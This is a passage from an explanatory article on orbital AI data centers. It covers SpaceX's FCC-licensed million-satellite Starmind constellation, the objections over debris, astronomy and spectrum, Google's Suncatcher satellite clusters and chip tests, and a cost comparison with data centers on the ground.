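Musk expects the first launch in the last quarter of 2027 and a larger deployment in 2028. Channel Insider reports that, as of August, SpaceX had not disclosed how many satellites would be on the first launch or named a customer. A full constellation of a million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would use 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of average US electricity consumption.

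### Four belts of satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC to fly satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. The FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX's description of the system as a first step towards a civilization that can "harness the Sun's full power". In March, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gave a more specific example of where the satellites could fly.

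| Altitude | Type of orbit | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | Tilted about 30 degrees to the equator | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | Near-polar, sun-synchronous | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | Tilted about 30 degrees to the equator | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | Near-polar, sun-synchronous | 253,858 |

The sun-synchronous satellites would fly in 44 rings, each at a slightly different height and with more than 11,000 satellites. Neighbors in a ring would be 4 km apart, so each satellite would pass a given point about half a second after the one ahead.

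The other half of the constellation would not have constant sunlight. At about 700 km, a satellite in an orbit tilted by 30 degrees spends 24 to 35 minutes of each 99-minute trip around the Earth in shadow. It would need about 70 kilowatt-hours of batteries, as much as an electric car, to keep a 120-kilowatt computer running through the longest of these periods. Without them, its chips would be idle for a quarter to a third of the time.

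### What the FCC authorized

The FCC's order, DA 26-1273, allows SpaceX up to a million satellites in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands below 600 km, but SpaceX has to submit a final plan before it deploys anything in the other four, which start at 686 km, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). All 998,240 satellites in the layout that SpaceX described in March were above 686 km, so it still needs the FCC's consent for the orbits it had proposed.

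SpaceX must also meet four deadlines, which Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists:

- One satellite by 25 November 2033.
- 100,000 satellites by the same date in 2035.
- 500,000 by 2038.
- The full million by 2040.

A satellite counts toward a deadline only once it is working in its assigned orbit. The first deadline is almost six years after Musk's target, so it should be easy to meet. The last would be very hard to meet, because SpaceX would have to add 250,000 satellites a year between 2038 and 2040, or about 685 a day.

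SpaceX hasn't said what a finished AI1 will weigh. If it weighs roughly 20 kg per kilowatt, like a recent Starlink satellite, the 120-kilowatt version would weigh about 2.4 tonnes. Launching 250,000 of them a year would take 6,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, at 100 tonnes per flight. That is more than 16 flights a day. SpaceX told the FCC that Starship could eventually lift millions of tonnes a year, which would be enough.

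SpaceX may never need as many satellites as its license allows. The FCC normally lets an operator that misses a later deadline keep the satellites already in use and cancels permission for the rest, so the license is more a limit than a forecast. It runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

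David (2026) reports in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* that the FCC justified the approval by its benefit to American leadership in space and AI. Smith notes that SpaceX's proposal is the only one the FCC has approved so far. The agency is still reviewing other companies' proposals, including Blue Origin's Project Sunrise.

### The dispute over debris

Satellite operators including Amazon and Viasat objected that Starmind would crowd low orbit and raise the risk of collisions. The Secure World Foundation, a research group that works on the sustainable use of space, asked for a thorough technical review, including the effects of all the launches and reentries.

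SpaceX answered that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 km. The arithmetic is correct. SpaceX counted a tube 1 km wide along each orbit, and the tubes for the 1,544 orbits in the layout above total about 55 million of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers available. But this percentage is a poor measure of safety, because another operator's satellite at the same height would cross the plane of each of those orbits twice per lap, at a relative speed of several kilometers per second. The full altitude bands take up about 7% of the volume, and anyone flying there would have to coordinate with SpaceX.

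SpaceX's better argument is its record of having one inactive satellite in orbit in March after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation (the years each satellite has flown, added together). SpaceX also plans to release Starmind satellites at a low altitude first, so that those with early faults come down quickly.

Starlink's record comes from lower orbits, though, where air drag removes a dead satellite within a few years. At 950 to 1,000 km, a dead satellite can stay up for centuries. If 1% of a million satellites failed at that altitude, there would be 10,000 large objects that nobody could steer, almost as many as there are Starlink satellites today.

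The FCC normally requires an operator to bring a satellite down within five years of the end of its mission. SpaceX asked to move some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun instead. The FCC postponed that decision, and SpaceX must justify any alternative to reentry before it launches the satellites that would use it, GeekRadar reports.

Retired satellites would find it hard to leave the Earth, because with electric thrusters a satellite at 975 km needs a speed change of roughly 7 km/s to escape into orbit around the Sun, but only about 0.4 km/s to spiral down into the atmosphere. One advantage of escape is that fewer satellites would burn up. If each satellite lasted five years, a full constellation would retire about 550 a day, or some 1,300 tonnes at the weight assumed above. By comparison, most estimates put the natural fall of meteoric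 dust and rock at tens of tonnes a day.

SpaceX acknowledges gaps in the science of how satellites burn up, and plans to time some reentries so that researchers can observe them. It would also begin with far fewer satellites than the license allows and adjust its plans if measurements showed a problem. This approach is sensible, but SpaceX has not committed to stopping at any particular level of pollution.

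### Astronomers, radio users and the limits of the FCC's authority

The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. Its members worry that satellites larger and higher than Starlink's would stay bright for longer, and that infrared telescopes would pick up heat from the satellites' radiators.

Higher satellites stay sunlit for more of the night. For an observer on the equator at an equinox, all satellites above the horizon at 550 km are in the Earth's shadow for almost six hours in the middle of the night. At 1,000 km, this dark period shrinks to about four hours. Farther from the equator, it can disappear in summer.

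SpaceX is aiming for magnitude 7 or fainter, the limit astronomers have asked for, which is just too faint to see with the naked eye under a dark sky. This target is not a license condition. SpaceX is testing ways to shade the panels and radiators or turn them away from observers. There is no accepted limit yet for infrared light, but SpaceX says it will work on one with the National Science Foundation, which funds many US observatories.

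The FCC responded to these objections by saying that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, Smith reports. SpaceX had argued the same in March, saying that the US law on environmental reviews excludes activities whose effects occur entirely outside the country, and that other agencies already review the launches. The astronomers reply that if the FCC doesn't consider the night sky when it licenses satellites, no other agency will.

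The FCC was much stricter about radio spectrum, which is clearly its job. Viasat, Amazon and companies that run wireless links on the ground feared interference. SpaceX replied that Viasat had wrongly assumed that every satellite would transmit all the time, although the radios would be only a backup for the lasers. The FCC made that promise binding. CircleID lists the terms:

- SpaceX may use 18.8–19.3 GHz to transmit to the ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz to transmit to the satellites, only for backup and emergency telemetry and commands.
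- It must coordinate with other satellite operators on those frequencies and accept interference from them.
- It must immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

SpaceX must also report to the FCC every 1 January and 1 July, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). The reports must include the number of satellites deployed and removed and, according to GeekRadar, actions to avoid close approaches.

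Opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the license, according to *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026). *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the environmental law group Earthjustice has accused the FCC of neglecting the environmental impact. Because the FCC's staff issued the order without a vote by the commissioners, opponents would normally have to ask the commissioners to review it before going to court.

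### Controlling a million satellites

SpaceX plans to control Starmind mainly through Starlink. Commands would go from the ground to a Starlink satellite and then by laser to Starmind, and the AI's answers would come back the same way. Each of the roughly 11,000 Starlink satellites would have to serve about 90 of the million Starmind satellites, far more than its few lasers could reach directly, so most Starmind satellites would have to relay data through each other. SpaceX confirms that lasers will carry traffic within the new network as well as to Starlink. Links between Starmind satellites should be easy in the sun-synchronous rings, where the next satellite is only 4 km away.

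The layout also simplifies the planning. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns orbital planes at a rate that depends on each orbit's height and tilt. SpaceX intends to give each layer a slightly different tilt so that the planes turn at the same rate and the layers keep their arrangement. Software can then plan for a repeating pattern, much as Chen and Ekici's managers in MEO planned for a fixed grid.

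Collision avoidance would have to be automatic. Starlink's satellites made about 20 avoidance maneuvers each in the six months to May 2026. At the same rate, a million satellites would make about 110,000 a day, more than one every second. The actual rate would depend on what else flies at those heights. SpaceX says it publishes a new predicted orbit for each satellite about once an hour. For Starmind, that would mean about 24 million predictions a day, and other operators would have to check their own satellites against them.

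Starmind's weak point is its dependence on Starlink. A failure of Starlink's ground software, like the one in July 2025, could cut Starmind off from both its customers and its main command channel. The backup radios are meant for troubleshooting individual satellites. If SpaceX had 500 antennas available and needed one minute per satellite, contacting every satellite once would take 33 hours.

Starmind's own computers could help with this, since planning routes for both constellations would take a tiny fraction of their capacity. SpaceX could put a copy of the control software on a few dozen of them as a backup in orbit, similar to Intel's but at a much lower altitude, though it has announced no plan to do so.

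### Why Suncatcher's satellites fly so close together

Google announced Suncatcher in November 2025. Its satellites would carry TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for its own data centers, in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. Google estimates that a solar panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy per year as the same panel on the ground, where nights, clouds and slanting light reduce its output.

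In a data center, the chips that run a large AI model exchange results over links that carry tens of terabits per second. Ordinary satellite laser links are around a hundred times slower, because most of the light misses the receiver after traveling thousands of kilometers. Google wants to use the same kind of optical equipment as in its data centers, but that equipment needs thousands of times more light than a typical satellite link delivers.

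Suncatcher solves this by flying its satellites closer together. Over 200 meters, a laser beam that spreads by 15 microradians widens by only 3 mm, so a small telescope can catch almost all of it. There is also room for several parallel beams between the same two satellites.

Google's example is a cluster of 81 satellites at about 650 km, all within 1 km of the center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. They would not hold fixed positions. A satellite whose orbit is slightly more oval than that of the cluster's center sinks below the center and pulls ahead, then rises above it and falls back. Its position relative to the center is approximately:

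x = A cos(nt), y = −2A sin(nt)

Here x is its height above the center, y is its distance ahead, A is the largest height difference, t is time, and n is the angular speed, one full turn per orbit. Every 98 minutes, the satellite therefore traces an ellipse twice as long as it is high, without using fuel. Google's researchers chose ellipses that keep all 81 satellites apart and added the pull of the Earth's bulge to their model. They concluded that small corrections would be enough to hold the cluster together.

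Those corrections would have to be precise. The formula holds only if all the satellites take exactly the same time to circle the Earth. If one satellite's average height is off by one meter, it drifts by about 9 meters per orbit, or 140 meters a day, which is roughly the distance to its neighbor. A satellite whose thrusters failed could be at risk of hitting others within about a day, and they would have to move out of its way. Sophia's modules avoid this problem within each sheet by joining the tiles together.

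### Tests on Google's links and chips

Google has tested both the link and the chips on the ground. In the link test, one pair of transceivers on a laboratory bench sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction at the same time, four times the speed of a Starlink laser. Ten terabits per second would take 13 such pairs. The test did not include the hardest part, keeping the beams aligned while both satellites move.

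Google tested the radiation tolerance of its Trillium chip, a TPU introduced in 2024, by putting it in a proton beam while it ran AI workloads. Bargatin and colleagues cite this test. Memory irregularities first appeared at almost three times the dose that Google expects over a five-year mission behind 10 mm of aluminum, and the chip survived 20 times the expected dose.

This is a good result for a chip not designed for space, but it depends on the shielding. With the 3.5 mm of aluminum that *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes at 600 km, the memory would take about two years to reach the dose at which irregularities began.

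Google considers the expected rate of data errors caused by single particles acceptable for answering users' requests, since a rare wrong answer affects one user. But an error during training can spread through the model, and Google says this needs further study.

As a next step, Google and Planet, which operates imaging satellites, plan to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. The test flight will show how TPUs work in orbit and whether two satellites can maintain a fast optical link. It can't test how to coordinate the movements of a cluster of 81 satellites, and it won't show whether the system is financially worthwhile.

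### The $200 threshold

Google's economic case depends on launch prices. Its researchers found that SpaceX's price per kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass the company had launched doubled. If that continued, the price would drop below $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s. Getting there from the Falcon Heavy rocket's lowest price, roughly $1,500 per kilogram, would take nine doublings, which would bring the total mass launched to about 500 times what it was when SpaceX offered that price. Google estimates that this would require around 180 Starship flights a year.

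At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite with the same power-to-mass ratio as a recent Starlink would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year over a five-year life. Google compares this with the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year that US data centers pay for electricity. Sunlight is free, so for an operator in orbit, the launch cost roughly replaces the electricity bill.

This comparison is useful, but it leaves out the cost of building the satellite and assumes that a trend drawn from a few rockets will hold for another decade. It also assumes that SpaceX will pass its savings on to customers, though with no serious competitor it could keep its prices high. High prices would affect Google more than SpaceX, which pays only its own costs to launch Starmind.

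### The cost of one kilowatt for one year

A fuller comparison has to include the satellite, the building it replaces and the chips. The figures below are round assumptions, chosen to show which costs matter most:

- A satellite weighs 20 kg per kilowatt of computing, costs $1,000 per kilogram to build without its chips, and lasts five years. The building cost is close to outside estimates for Starlink.
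- A data center on the ground costs $12,000 per kilowatt without its chips and lasts 15 years.
- Electricity on the ground costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and other losses add 20%.
- Chips cost $30,000 per kilowatt in both places and last five years.

| Yearly cost per kilowatt | Ground | Orbit, launch at $3,600 per kg | Orbit, launch at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $840 | $0 | $0 |
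| Building or satellite | $800 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Launch | $0 | $14,400 | $800 |
| Chips | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $7,640 | $24,400 | $10,800 |

At a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, about that of a full Falcon 9, computing in orbit costs more than three times as much as on the ground. At Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram, it still costs 41% more. Even free launches would not close the gap, because the satellite costs five times as much per year as the building on the ground. To match the ground at Google's threshold, SpaceX or Google would have to build satellites for about $210 per kilogram, which is cheap for a spacecraft but about ten times the price per kilogram of a family car.

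The table also treats chips as equally reliable in orbit and on the ground. At Forethought's assumed failure rate of 9% a year, an unrepaired satellite would average about 80% of its original capacity over five years, raising the cost per working kilowatt from $10,800 to $13,500. Chips fail on the ground too, but a technician can replace one board and keep everything around it in use.

Costs would also rise if operators had to retire their satellites early, as GAO warns they might. If a satellite lasted three years, its yearly cost, including launch, would rise from $4,800 to $8,000.

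### What supporters reply

SpaceX told the FCC that orbital data centers are the most cost-effective way to build computing infrastructure. It gave the FCC no cost breakdown, but some of the assumptions in the table could well be too pessimistic.

The most important factor is weight. SpaceX designed Starlink for communications, and a satellite built around solar panels and chips should need less mass per kilowatt. At 10 kg per kilowatt, with the same building cost per kilogram, the total at Google's threshold falls to $8,400, only 10% more than on the ground. Electricity prices on Earth could also rise. At $3,000 per kilowatt-year, the top of Google's range, the ground total would be $9,800, and the heavier satellite's total would be within about 10% of that.

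Chips account for most of the cost of a data center both in orbit and on the ground, so a modest advantage in something else could decide which is the better choice. Supporters of orbital data centers stress speed most. New data centers on the ground need land, permits and a grid connection, which can take years to obtain. An operator that could sell all the computing it had might accept a higher cost to start sooner.

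Timing weakens that argument, though. The power shortage is pressing now, while launches still cost thousands of dollars per kilogram and orbit adds almost $17,000 per kilowatt-year in costs. By the mid-2030s, when Google expects launches to be cheap enough, utilities will have had ten years to build power plants and lines.
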